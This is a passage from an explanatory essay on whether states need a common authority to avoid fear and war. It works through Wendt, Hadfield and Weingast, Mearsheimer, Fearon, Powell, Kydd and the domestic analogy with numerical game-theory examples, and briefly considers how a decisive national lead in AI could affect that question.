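Axelrod's players may change their behaviour, but not what they want. Wendt thought states change both. In his theory, called constructivism, a state learns from its dealings with others whether they are friends or enemies, and what its own interests are.

He illustrated this with first contact between humanity and an alien civilisation. If the aliens arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as enemies. If they came in one ship with what seemed to be a message of peace, people would be alert but would probably try to reassure them in return. Before that first gesture, people have no experience that would justify judging the aliens hostile. Each side's response then shapes what the other expects, and after enough exchanges these expectations become fixed and define the relationship. In the same way, states that keep threatening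 each other learn to be enemies.

Wendt described a range of relationships between states. In a competitive system, each state treats another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic one, states care only about their own gains. In a cooperative one, they regard the security of each as the responsibility of all. The Prisoner's Dilemma can show how much these attitudes matter. Suppose A values each point B receives at *w* points. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3*w* to A, and cheating a cooperator is still worth 5, because the victim gets nothing. Once *w* reaches two thirds, A no longer gains by cheating, whatever B does. If *w* is −1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, so the two states have nothing to gain from an agreement.

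Wendt agreed with Hobbes that a single aggressor can force peaceful neighbours to arm, but he thought the damage depends on whether those neighbours already trust each other when the aggressor appears. If they do, they are likely to resist it together, but otherwise they will struggle to form an alliance and may quarrel once the danger has passed. Wendt also warned that enmity is hard to unlearn, because a competitive system rewards competition and punishes trust.

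Wendt's main example of unlearning was Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy. Soviet doctrine had held that conflict between capitalist and socialist states was unavoidable. Gorbachev rejected this and recognised that aggressive Soviet conduct had helped sustain the conflict. He withdrew Soviet forces from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe and made larger arms cuts than he asked of the West, to take away its "excuse" for fearing the Soviet Union. Wendt stressed that such steps would soon have ended if the West had not rewarded them.

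The Soviet Union was also losing an economic and military competition it could not afford, and its nuclear weapons made concessions safer. Wendt granted both points but replied that another leader might have responded to the same decline with aggression. That seems right, and Western fear fell while the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear warheads, which supports his argument.

Relations between Moscow and Washington have since deteriorated badly. This too is consistent with the theory, since states that have stopped seeing each other as enemies can learn to do so again. That makes the theory easier to apply after an event than before it. Wendt stated that constructivism does not predict peace and that governments cannot change some social structures. A government deciding whether to disarm would need to know in advance whether its rival will respond as the West did to Gorbachev.

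### Law without an enforcer

Reciprocity works only if the parties agree on what counts as cheating. They often disagree, and one side's punishment looks to the other like an unprovoked breach. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast addressed this problem in *What is Law?* (2011). In their view, law does not require police, but it does require an identifiable body that deliberately classifies acts as wrongful, and people who mostly avoid those acts as a result.

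In the model, one seller and two buyers trade round after round. The seller can sometimes save money by giving one buyer a worse delivery than it paid for. No court can punish the seller, so the buyers can punish it only by not buying for a round.

Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose the price is 100, a proper delivery costs the seller 40 and the discount factor is 0.5. The seller earns 60 on each honest sale. By cheating one buyer it saves 40, but if that buyer alone refuses the next purchase, the seller loses 60 a round later, which is worth only 30 today. Cheating pays. If both buyers refuse, the loss is worth 60 today and cheating does not pay. In general, with price *P* and delivery cost *c*, the seller needs both buyers to boycott before it is deterred when:

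δ*P*/(1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ)

With these numbers, that is any cost between about 33 and 50.

Each buyer has its own idea of a bad delivery. A firm that keeps almost no stock may regard a one-day delay as a serious breach, while another would not care. The second buyer therefore cannot tell whether the first has a fair complaint, and the seller cannot tell which acts will set off a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast add a third party that publicly classifies deliveries as wrongful or not but has no power to punish anyone. Its classifications give both buyers the same signal, which the seller can predict.

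A buyer who was not cheated still has to give up a profitable purchase to punish a seller who cheated someone else. Suppose a proper delivery is worth 150 to each buyer and a bad one is worth nothing. Without deterrence, one delivery in five is bad, so a buyer's average profit is 20 a round (0.8 × 150 − 100), compared with 50 if every delivery were good. Boycotting costs the buyer 20 now. With a discount factor of 0.5, all future rounds together are worth as much as one present round, so complete deterrence would be worth 30. If the public rulings cover only a share *r* of what this buyer considers wrongful, deterrence is worth 30*r*. Even a buyer sure that its boycott will secure deterrence should take part only if *r* is at least two thirds.

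In the model, a buyer who fails to boycott shows that the rulings no longer serve its interests. The other buyer then stops boycotting too, and the seller can cheat freely. Each buyer therefore punishes wrongs against the other to keep its own protection.

This gives Hadfield and Weingast an unusual explanation for familiar features of the rule of law. The rulings have to be general, so that everyone who helps to punish can expect some protection in return. They have to be stable, so that today's punishment shows what is likely to happen tomorrow. The process must be open to new kinds of complaint, and the reasoning must be impersonal, so that people can predict it. A body that depends on volunteers loses its enforcers when its rulings stop serving them, whereas a sovereign with an army can enforce biased rules for a long time.

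*Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2013) reinterprets several historical cases in this light. According to *Discovering Law* (Kerekes and Williamson), the Icelandic Commonwealth had an elaborate legal system but no coercive state between 930 and 1262. Chieftains agreed on laws and settled disputes at a national assembly, the Althing, where an official recited the law. No executive carried out the judgments, so the winner of a case had to enforce the ruling with the help of relatives and allies. A court could declare the loser an outlaw, whom anyone could kill without penalty.

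Icelanders do not seem to have been poorer for it. Geloso and Leeson (2020), in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, compared human height, wages and population growth across medieval Europe and found no sign that people under governments lived better. But living standards may be a poor guide to how safe people felt. Late in the Commonwealth, a few families gathered most of the chieftaincies and fought one another for decades, until the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler.

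California's gold miners arrived before there was a state government to protect their claims, so camps held meetings and wrote codes that limited how much ground a miner could hold and required the holder to work it. When someone jumped a claim, neighbours could use the code to decide whose side to take. But punishment may not have mattered much. In *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* (2004), Andrea McDowell used the camps to test the economist Robert Sugden's theory that people will keep to a rule with little or no threat of punishment if it saves them all from harmful confrontations. On that theory, miners may have respected each other's claims because small claims were not worth fighting over.

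The codes also protected only some people. Miners drove many foreigners off the goldfields, and settlers killed thousands of Native Californians. Wendt's society of states had the same defect, since states that recognised one another did not extend their restraint to outsiders.

The account in Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* falls between shared rules and a central authority. It centralizes the job of saying what counts as a breach in one common body but leaves punishment to everyone else. A state that joined would give up the right to be the final judge of its own conduct but keep its weapons. The World Trade Organization comes fairly close, but only the injured country retaliates there, whereas uninjured parties also do so in the model. Hadfield and Weingast note that some international lawyers already see "outcasting", or shutting a lawbreaker out of the benefits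 of cooperation, as a way of enforcing law between states.

The arrangement would be much harder to apply to the largest powers. A treaty between Russia and the United States has no other members to join a boycott, and outsiders may lose too much by punishing either country. Hadfield and Weingast also do not explain how the parties come to accept a common judge. A great power will probably want a veto over rulings against itself, and weaker members will have little reason to help enforce the decisions of a judge that cannot rule against the strongest.

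### Whether trust comes before institutions

Strong institutions may be a result of low fear and not its cause. Norway and Sweden can sign agreements easily because neither expects the other to attack. If their institutions are only a result of low fear, copying them would not reduce the fear between India and Pakistan. The realist John Mearsheimer, whose criticism of institutions prompted Wendt's 1995 article, thinks that the distribution of power determines how much institutions can do.

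Wendt conceded that cooperation evolves slowly and requires states that do not already treat each other's gains as losses. Cooperation is therefore hardest to start between states that distrust each other, even though they need it most. He also acknowledged that realists could explain cooperation within the West by its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

Yet some institutions began between recent enemies. In 1950, only five years after the Second World War, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common authority to make war between the two countries materially impossible. Fear of Germany was a reason for the plan, so the institution can hardly have come from trust alone. But Allied troops were still in West Germany and the United States was protecting both countries, which made the risk much easier to accept.

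The end of the Cold War partly tested the realist explanation that the Soviet threat held Western Europe together. If nothing else had, Western European states should have begun to fear one another again once the threat disappeared. Wendt suggested in 1992 that forty years of cooperation might have given them a common identity that would survive. They have not gone back to preparing for war with each other, which favours Wendt's view. However, American forces also stayed in Europe, so the test did not isolate the effect of institutions.

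In repeated play, fear and institutions can each affect the other. Two states that each see a three-quarters chance that the other is a cheat are too suspicious to cooperate at a discount factor of 0.6. If regular meetings and a long-term agreement raise the discount factor to 0.8, they can cooperate without trusting each other any more than before. A record of kept promises may then lower their suspicion and make the next agreement easier. If each state instead put the chance of a cheat at nine in ten, even a discount factor of 0.8 would be too low. States this suspicious would have to begin with agreements in which being cheated does very little harm, or one of them would have to take a risk like the one Gorbachev took.

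## The case that shifting power causes the fear, whatever the rules

Gorbachev's concessions gave Western governments evidence about his own aims, but not about what a later leader in Moscow would want or how strong that leader's army would be. Scholars who trace fear to power think this uncertainty is the underlying cause of fear between states. In their view, a state has good reason to fear a rival that is growing stronger, because the rival may break today's promises once it has the power to.

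### Institutions as a mirror of power

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derived this fear from five assumptions. No authority stands above states, and every state has some ability to attack. No state can be certain that another will not attack, since intentions are hard to read and can change quickly. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. Mearsheimer argued that none of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but together they make states fear each other and seek as much power as they can relative to their rivals, because the strongest state is the safest.

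He accepted that the level of fear varies but thought it could never become trivial. Britain and France had been West Germany's allies for decades when Germany reunited, yet both immediately began to think about the dangers of a united Germany.

Mearsheimer argued that powerful states write the rules to keep or increase their share of power. He agreed that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he saw it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and credited the peace to the balance of power between the two blocs.

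He also thought that institutionalists had concentrated on cheating and overlooked a second obstacle, the division of the gains. Suppose an agreement would bring one state 3 and its rival 5. A government that cares only about its own gain will sign, but one that expects its rival to turn the extra 2 into weapons may refuse, even if inspections and the threat of retaliation rule out cheating.

Mearsheimer cited Stephen Krasner's research on international communications, which found that governments worried very little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. But Krasner studied advanced industrial states, and Mearsheimer conceded that fear for their survival could hardly explain the concern. The research shows that governments care about relative gains, but not that they do so because they fear attack.

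### The institutionalist reply

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, began with Mearsheimer's 1990 forecasts that NATO might well fall apart without the Soviet threat and that the European Community would weaken. Five years later, both were expanding. Keohane and Martin also asked why governments would spend money and stake their reputations on institutions that made no difference. Ruggie (1995), replying to Mearsheimer in the same journal, pointed out that American policymakers had pursued institutional aims in creating NATO and supporting European unification, against the opposition of realists at home.

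Keohane and Martin argued that governments plan for the worst because they lack information about each other's intentions. Realists have always valued intelligence about rivals, so they should also value an institution that supplies it.

They thought relative gains mattered only under some conditions, depending on the number of major states and whether military technology favours attack or defence. Institutions can also help states divide the gains. Usually more than one agreement would leave everyone better off, and states may fail to cooperate because each prefers a different one. A common body can single out one agreement for all of them to accept. It can also publish members' military spending, so each can see whether the gains remain even.

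Keohane and Martin did not claim that institutions work regardless of power or always make war less likely, and their evidence supports this modest position. New rules on tanker equipment greatly reduced deliberate oil discharges at sea, and the European Community helped Britain organise sanctions against Argentina during the Falklands War. But the tanker rules did not concern security, and the sanctions required cooperation among friendly states, so neither case shows that an institution can calm two states that expect to fight each other.

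### Why a peaceful bargain can fail

Mearsheimer's argument is also incomplete, because neither anarchy nor suspicion explains by itself why rival states fail to reach a settlement. Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war is costly for both sides, so there should be some settlement that each prefers to fighting.

Fearon found two convincing explanations. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russia badly underrated the Japanese army. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not reveal its war plan without making victory less likely. Better information might prevent such a war, as Keohane and Martin would expect.

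The second explanation is a commitment problem. One state does not believe another's promise because the other will later have both the power and the motive to break it. This problem can arise even if the states understand each other's motives perfectly and neither wants conquest for its own sake, because no one can make the state that gains power keep its promise.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a province's revenue, which is worth 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war would impose a one-time cost of 1 on each side, and the winner would keep the province for good. This year each state has a 0.5 chance of winning. One state is declining, and both governments know that its chance will be 0.2 from next year.

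Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to either state. Fighting next year would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to the declining state. If it waits, its rival will therefore need to concede only 0.1 a year from then on, which is also worth 1. The most the declining state can get this year is the whole revenue. Waiting is worth at most:

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

This is far below 4, so the declining state attacks. To make waiting equally attractive, the rising state would have to hand over 3.1 this year, but there is only 1 to give. Both states would prefer an equal split of the revenue forever, worth 5 to each, to war. The rising state would sign such a treaty now, but next year it could demand 0.9 a year, and its weakened rival would do better to agree than to fight.

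The rising state could offer more, but not enough to persuade the declining state to wait. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out the most that such a state can credibly promise. The rising state could get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting next year, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. That leaves at most 3 for the declining state, which makes waiting worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, still less than the 4 it would get by fighting now.

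Powell showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, avoiding war saves 2. The rising state could get 4 by force now or 7 next year. That 7 is worth 6.3 today, so the shift is 2.3, which is more than the 2 saved by avoiding war.

Fearon stressed that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, for example, nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States, but Fearon argued that Washington feared the bargaining power of a state that controlled so much of the world's oil.

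Placing more value on the future helps cooperation in Axelrod's repeated game, but it can make this problem worse because it increases the value of what a declining state is about to lose. The declining state in the example fights because it is patient. If a payment next year were worth only half as much as one today, the whole stream would be worth 2 and fighting now would be worth nothing, so the state would rather take this year's revenue in peace.

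A higher cost of war, by contrast, makes states less likely to fight over a shift in power. Powell also considered wars that permanently destroy part of the prize. If war would destroy a quarter of it, very patient states fight only when the chance of victory shifts by more than one third. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make them fight. This is somewhat reassuring about nuclear-armed rivals, unless one of them believes it can strike without retaliation.

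### The logic in 1914 and 1939

German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Austria feared for the stability of its empire. Russia might have wished to promise restraint to avoid a war while it was still relatively weak, but Fearon thought such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He did not think Russia's inability to make a credible promise caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

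The 1930s are a difficult case for anyone who relies on information to reduce fear, because better information brought the war closer. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what would satisfy him. According to Powell, after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain that he wanted more than it would ever concede.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. But in a model by Fearon that Powell describes, two states can keep redividing territory peacefully as long as each transfer changes the military odds only slightly. War becomes a danger when a single transfer, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. This supports giving up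 weapons in small steps, provided that no single step is decisive.

### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift in a day. Suppose the two states remain equally strong, but whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Attacking first is then worth 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 to either state. Each needs at least that much to stay at peace, and no division of a province worth 10 can give both that much. If the attacker's chance is 0.55, each needs only 4.5, and many divisions are acceptable to both. With these numbers, peace becomes impossible once the attacker's chance exceeds 0.6. Powell saw this as the same problem as a rising rival, because a state that bargains instead of attacking gives the other side the chance to strike first.

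Jervis identified two conditions that determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to take territory than to hold it. The second is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Geography and technology influence both.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | The most dangerous case: arming for safety looks like arming for conquest, and waiting is risky | Arming still causes alarm, but both states can be fairly safe at once |
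| Weapons can be told apart | Peaceful states get some warning of aggression, but aggression may pay | The safest case: a state can protect itself without threatening anyone |

Jervis's account helps explain why fear varies under the same anarchy, and it does not require states to like or trust one another. It also gives rules a practical use. For example, an agreement to keep tanks and bridging equipment away from a frontier makes a surprise attack harder, whatever either government intends.

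Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often rules out peace by itself. Even in 1914, when European leaders apparently had extreme views about this advantage, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack, and they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that the advantage reduces the number of settlements both sides can accept, which makes every other quarrel more dangerous.

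### Costly signals of good intent

A peaceful government cannot prove that it is peaceful with words alone, because an aggressor would say the same things. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that making a sacrifice can reassure other states if trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are.

With the payoffs used earlier, a peaceful state with Stag Hunt payoffs gains 2 if its rival trusts it (4 instead of 2), while a cheat with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs gains 4 by exploiting that trust (5 instead of 1). The cheat would therefore be willing to make any simple sacrifice that the peaceful state would make to win trust, so the sacrifice alone does not show that a state is peaceful.

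Suppose instead that a state scraps part of its invasion force, which lowers its payoff by 1 and also takes 4 off what it could gain by exploiting a trusting rival. A peaceful state still does better by making the cut, getting 3 instead of 2. A state that plans to cheat would get 0 and does better by keeping its tanks. A rival that sees the cut can therefore infer that the state is peaceful.

Kydd applied his theory to Gorbachev, whose withdrawal of forces from Eastern Europe fits this pattern well. A Soviet leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those forces there. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for it. The result is evidence against the claim that states must always assume the worst, though people in a laboratory do not risk being conquered if they misread a signal.

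Signals of intent cannot solve the problem in the worked example, because the declining state already knows exactly what its rival wants. The rising state would have to give up some of its future strength. Fearon noted that it may have good reason to do so, since this could prevent an attack while it is still weak. He interpreted an old European practice in this way, in which states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains.

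### What a rule or an authority would have to change

A rule can prevent the war in the example by slowing the shift in power. Suppose a treaty spreads the same fall in the declining state's chances evenly over five years. Each year, the rising state can then keep the peace by conceding part of the revenue.

| Year | Declining state's chance of winning | Value to it of fighting | Revenue it needs that year to stay at peace |
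|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| 6 onwards | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

In the first year, for instance, the declining state gets 0.94 now plus 0.9 × 3.4, which comes to 4, the same as it would get by fighting. The rising state gets a total of 6 by making these transfers, compared with 4 from an immediate war, so it has a reason to accept the slower pace. Capping the shift in power also works, because if the declining state's chance of winning fell to 0.44 and stayed there, waiting would be worth up to 4.06 to it, more than the 4 from fighting.

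This treaty needs no outside enforcer as long as the declining state can see a breach coming and attack in time. A secret leap in strength would defeat it, as would a leap in something the treaty does not cover. New START capped deployed warheads but did not limit many other sources of power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that AI could give one state a decisive advantage very quickly.

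An institution could also help the states divide the revenue, as Keohane and Martin suggested. The declining state will tolerate a one-year fall in its chances from 0.5 to about 0.43 if the rising state concedes only the minimum, or to about 0.23 if the rising state concedes everything it can credibly promise. A shared expectation of generous terms could therefore prevent some wars, though not the one in the example.

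Rules can help even when power is not shifting. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model of this problem, at least one very patient state prefers war if fighting would destroy less than the two sides spend on deterring each other. If arms took 6 per cent of their combined resources every year, a war that permanently destroyed 5 per cent of them would look worthwhile to that state. A treaty that cut military spending to 3 per cent could remove that motive.

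An authority could allow the shift in power but constrain the rising state. It would have to guarantee the declining state at least 0.4 a year, which is worth 4. Once the rising state was strong, it could break the agreement and take 0.9 a year instead of the agreed 0.6. The extra 0.3 a year is worth 3, so the expected penalty would have to be at least that large. The authority would also have to collect the penalty from a state that had become much harder to defeat. If the rising state could outgrow the authority as well, the guarantee would be worth no more than the rising state's own promise. Powell found the same difficulty between factions inside a state.

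A non-aggression pact does not remove the fear caused by shifting power if it leaves both armies free to grow. An inspectorate does not remove it either if it only reports, accurately, that one side will soon be much stronger. The declining state may even learn from those reports how long it has left to attack.

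## Whether states are enough like persons for the comparison to hold

Hobbes wrote about frightened individuals, and advocates of a world authority apply his conclusion to states, a step called the domestic analogy. Bull's *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966) defined it as the argument that because individuals must stand in awe of a common power to live in peace, states must too. Bull became its best-known critic. *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986) attributes this partly to his view that explaining one thing by analogy with another was "a sign of infancy in a subject".

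### What the analogy claims

Suganami (1985), in *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945*, adapted a three-step argument from the Scottish jurist James Lorimer: experience shows that individuals need a government to live together in an orderly way; states are like individuals; therefore, states need an international government. The first step generalises from experience and the second asserts a likeness, so evidence can count against either.

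Suganami contrasted this with reasoning that does not depend on states being like persons. For example, no social system, whether of states or of persons, can work unless enough of its members are willing to tolerate it. The argument for a penalty in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also of this kind, because it applies to any two parties with those payoffs. An objection to the analogy therefore does not refute that argument, although it still has to be shown that real states have such payoffs.

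People who use the analogy differ in how much of domestic life they want to copy. In its weaker form, states stay sovereign but acquire some domestic institutions, such as a court, while in its stronger form they merge into a world state. William Jay, a nineteenth-century American peace campaigner, hoped for an international court eventually but proposed to start with an arbitration clause in the next treaty between the United States and France. He argued for his plan by pointing to citizens who take their complaints to court instead of using force. The lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht wanted international law to follow private law, which did not recognise contracts made under duress. International law had traditionally accepted treaties that a victor imposed.

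Many advocates of binding rules therefore rely on the analogy too. Suganami (1989), in *The domestic analogy and world order proposals*, called them the "legal school" and contrasted them with a "diplomatic school" that trusts older practices such as diplomacy and neutrality. Bull rejected both forms of the analogy. He even thought the United Nations Charter's limits on force did harm because they interfered with the balance of power.

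The political theorist Charles Beitz examined the likeness itself. Beitz (1999), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, a revised edition of a 1979 book, named four conditions that must hold before Hobbes's prediction of war carries over to states:

1. The actors in international relations are states.
2. States have roughly equal power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
3. Each state can run its internal affairs independently of what the others do in theirs.
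4. No state can rely on the others to follow rules unless a superior power enforces them.

Beitz argued that none of the four holds.

### Sleep, death and defeat

The individuals Hobbes described are easy to kill. Bull recounted Spinoza's point that a person has to sleep every night, often falls ill and eventually grows old. A commonwealth is less vulnerable because it can keep up a defence that does not depend on any one member, with some standing guard while others sleep.

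Bull took a second difference from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that war is always a series of blows rather than a single instantaneous one, and that both sides can think again between them. Unlike a murder victim, a defeated state may also return, as Poland did in 1918 after disappearing from the map in 1795. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, adds that because states are artificial, people can take them apart and reassemble them to restore peace after an invasion.

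This matters for trust because, in the Stag Hunt, a state can tolerate less suspicion when betrayal would harm it more. Let *L* be how much worse off a state is if its rival betrays it than if both had armed from the start. With the earlier payoffs, a state gains 1 by cooperating with a faithful rival, so cooperating is worth the risk as long as its suspicion is no higher than 1/(1 + *L*).

| What betrayal would mean | *L* | Highest suspicion at which cooperation makes sense |
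|---|---|---|
| A setback from which the victim soon recovers | 1 | 1/2 |
| The loss in the original table | 2 | 1/3 |
| A lost war | 6 | 1/7 |
| Death | 99 | 1/100 |

A person who might die if betrayed has to be almost certain that the other party can be trusted, so it is easy to see why Hobbes thought only a sovereign could provide that certainty. A state that expects to survive a betrayal can accept much more doubt. The numbers are only illustrative.

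Some states are destroyed permanently, as Carthage was by Rome. Poland regained its independence only after 123 years of partition, too late to help most of the people who had lived under it. A ruler who expects to lose power or be executed after a defeat may fear defeat as much as any individual fears death, even if the country would eventually recover.

### Unequal states

Great powers are less vulnerable than small ones, and for long periods islands were safer than countries with land frontiers. Bull mentioned that people between the wars described Canada as living in a "fireproof house", while Belgium and Holland were in the front line. He considered this unequal vulnerability a basic condition of the order states had developed.

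According to Beitz, equality in Hobbes's argument both prevents any one party from ending the anarchy by subduing the rest and makes the first step towards peace reckless for everyone. Among unequal states, a strong one may be able to take that step at little risk, and Beitz thought it might then have a duty to do so. By the formula above, a great power that would lose only 1 from betrayal can cooperate at a suspicion of up to one half, while a small neighbour that would lose 99 can cooperate only at a suspicion of up to one in a hundred. If the great power moves first, in a way that is visible and hard to reverse, the neighbour no longer has to guess whether the great power will cooperate.

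Unequal power is a good objection to treating all states alike, but a weaker one for the relationships that cause most concern. The United States and the Soviet Union were close enough in power for each to threaten the other's survival. Inequality also doesn't stop the weaker side from being afraid. Belgium had good reason to fear Germany in 1914, and its weakness increased the danger.

### Whose misery counts

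Hobbes thought armed rulers spare their subjects the misery of life without a government, which some readers have found inconvenient. Suganami noticed that Frederick Schuman, who wanted a world state, quoted Hobbes's comparison of rulers to gladiators but replaced this qualification with an ellipsis.

Bull argued that anarchy is more tolerable among states than among individuals. He drew on Hobbes's remark and added that states are less vulnerable than individuals, differ more in how vulnerable they are, and are more self-sufficient economically. Suganami asked who is supposed to find anarchy tolerable. Hobbes's remark is about the people who live in states, but in his other points Bull treats the state as if it were a person with a life of its own.

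A state can do very well while its people suffer terribly. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and came out of it a superpower. An advocate of world authority who cares about people can therefore accept everything Spinoza and Clausewitz said and still think that anarchy does people too much harm. Beitz doubted Hobbes's claim about misery, and replied that even if it was accurate, it would only make an agreement between states less urgent and would not make it undesirable.

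In *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, Grewal offers another explanation of why Hobbes never proposed a world sovereign. On this reading, Hobbes thought a state that could keep the peace at home was unlikely to wage aggressive war abroad, so the cure for civil strife would also reduce war between states. Bull had found nothing in Hobbes to suggest that a state's kind of government affects how it behaves abroad. Grewal concedes that Hobbes more often implied his theory of international relations than stated it, so the reading is partly a reconstruction. If it is right, Hobbes did not rely on the domestic analogy when thinking about peace between states.

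### Punishing something made of people

A state is a person only in law, and no court can jail it. The case for a common power depends on penalties, which work differently on states than on individuals. Hobbes's threat works because whoever decides to break the agreement also suffers the punishment. When an authority punishes a state, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. Suppose a leader gets the full benefit of cheating, worth 2, but feels only a quarter of any penalty. The expected penalty then has to be 8, rather than 2, to deter the leader. The authority could try to punish leaders personally, but it would first have to remove them from a country whose army obeys them.

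The political scientist Inis Claude, whom Suganami discusses, thought that conflicts between states were better compared to conflicts between large groups within a country than to robbery. Governments manage such group conflicts more by political adjustment than by arrest. The comparison with group conflicts seems much closer, but it is less encouraging for advocates of a world state, because governments sometimes fail to manage these conflicts and civil war follows. Suganami doubted that the world could be much more cohesive than a badly governed country in which civil war is a real threat.

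Cooperation can also be easier because states consist of people. Beitz pointed to multinational companies and networks of middle-ranking officials, whose interests cross borders and who put pressure on their own governments. He did not think this always favoured peace. He also acknowledged that experience had largely disappointed scholars who had hoped technical cooperation would gradually spread into politics.

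Beitz argued against the third and fourth conditions mostly with economic examples. A government that wants full employment or low inflation depends on what other governments do, so it may have to cooperate to serve its own interest. Governments also follow the rules of bodies such as the Postal Union and the World Health Organization without a police force to make them. These examples refute the claim that states can never rely on one another. But a government has little to gain by breaking postal rules, so its compliance with them is almost no evidence of whether it would keep a limit on missiles.

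Dependence can also give states more to fight about. Beitz replied that violence disrupts the stable conditions on which trade and finance rely, and that armies often cannot get what a state wants. Both points are sensible, but Germany and Britain were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

### The nuclear test

Clausewitz's argument seems not to hold for nuclear powers, since a war could now be a single fatal blow. Grewal notes that Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, came to support a global state because of this danger. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that nuclear weapons had also made states more equal, and so more like Hobbes's individuals.

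Bull accepted that nuclear weapons could in theory produce a "unit veto system", in which every state could instantly destroy every other, but he saw no sign that their spread had removed the inequalities between states. Beitz replied to Gauthier in much the same way, arguing that most states would never have nuclear weapons and that those that did would differ in their ability to survive an attack and hit back.

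The conduct of the nuclear powers is the more important evidence. Bull observed that fear kept the United States and the Soviet Union in the posture of gladiators and did not lead them to set up a common power. The two states also improvised rules to limit the danger, including arms control and ways of managing crises, and Bull compared these rules to Hobbes's "articles of peace".

Spinoza's point helps to explain why. Nuclear weapons made states easier to kill, but a missile submarine on patrol is like a guard who stays awake even if the rest of the country is destroyed. Hobbes's sleeping victim cannot take revenge, but a nuclear state can, and the threat of revenge provides some of the deterrence that Hobbes expected from the sovereign.

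This record is strong evidence that vulnerability alone does not produce a world government. It is weaker evidence that nuclear anarchy is safe, since luck may partly explain the absence of nuclear war.

### A decisive lead in AI

Submarines protect a state only while they stay hidden. If one state's AI could locate its rival's submarines and disable the systems that command them, the rival would face a single fatal blow, while the leader would face nothing comparable. Rendall and colleagues warn about this kind of sudden decisive advantage, though nobody knows whether AI will make it possible.

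Such a lead would make the weaker side as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals, but the two sides would not be equal, and his argument depends on both conditions. The weaker side would have reason to want a common power because it was vulnerable, but the stronger side would have no reason to submit to one unless the two were equal. A leading state that felt safe could become the common power itself, which would be Hobbes's sovereignty by conquest rather than by agreement.

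Rival states are more likely to agree to a shared authority while neither knows who will lead. Suppose winning the race is worth 5 to each state, losing it is worth 0 and a shared authority is worth 3. A state will prefer the authority as long as it puts its chance of winning below 60 per cent. Two rivals that each put their chance at 70 per cent would both refuse, although at least one of them must be overconfident.

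AI could also have the opposite effect. If it gave small states or private groups the means to do catastrophic damage, the weakest could kill the strongest, and states would resemble Hobbes's individuals more closely than they ever have.

### What a failed analogy leaves open

States differ from persons so much that the need for government at home does not establish a need for world government. But this does not show that states can manage with rules alone, because they may still have good reason to fear each other. In Powell's model, for instance, a declining state attacks because of what it expects to lose, and this result does not depend on how easily states can be destroyed.

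Bull needed separate evidence that shared rules keep order, and *Class on Hedley Bull*, a set of lecture notes, finds some of his evidence weak. Bull pointed out that even Nazi Germany kept to ordinary rules in dealing with its allies. The notes argue that the same could be said of the Mongol invaders, and that it is not clear why shared norms are needed to explain such conduct. They also describe a realist reply, which Mearsheimer would recognise, that norms exist but only pass on the influence of the powerful states behind them.

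The case for rules also relies on evidence about individuals. The gold miners who respected one another's claims and the Icelanders who enforced the Althing's judgments were people dealing with their neighbours. Anyone who rejects Hobbes's comparison because states are not persons has to be equally cautious about this evidence.

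## Whether agreements hold without an outside enforcer

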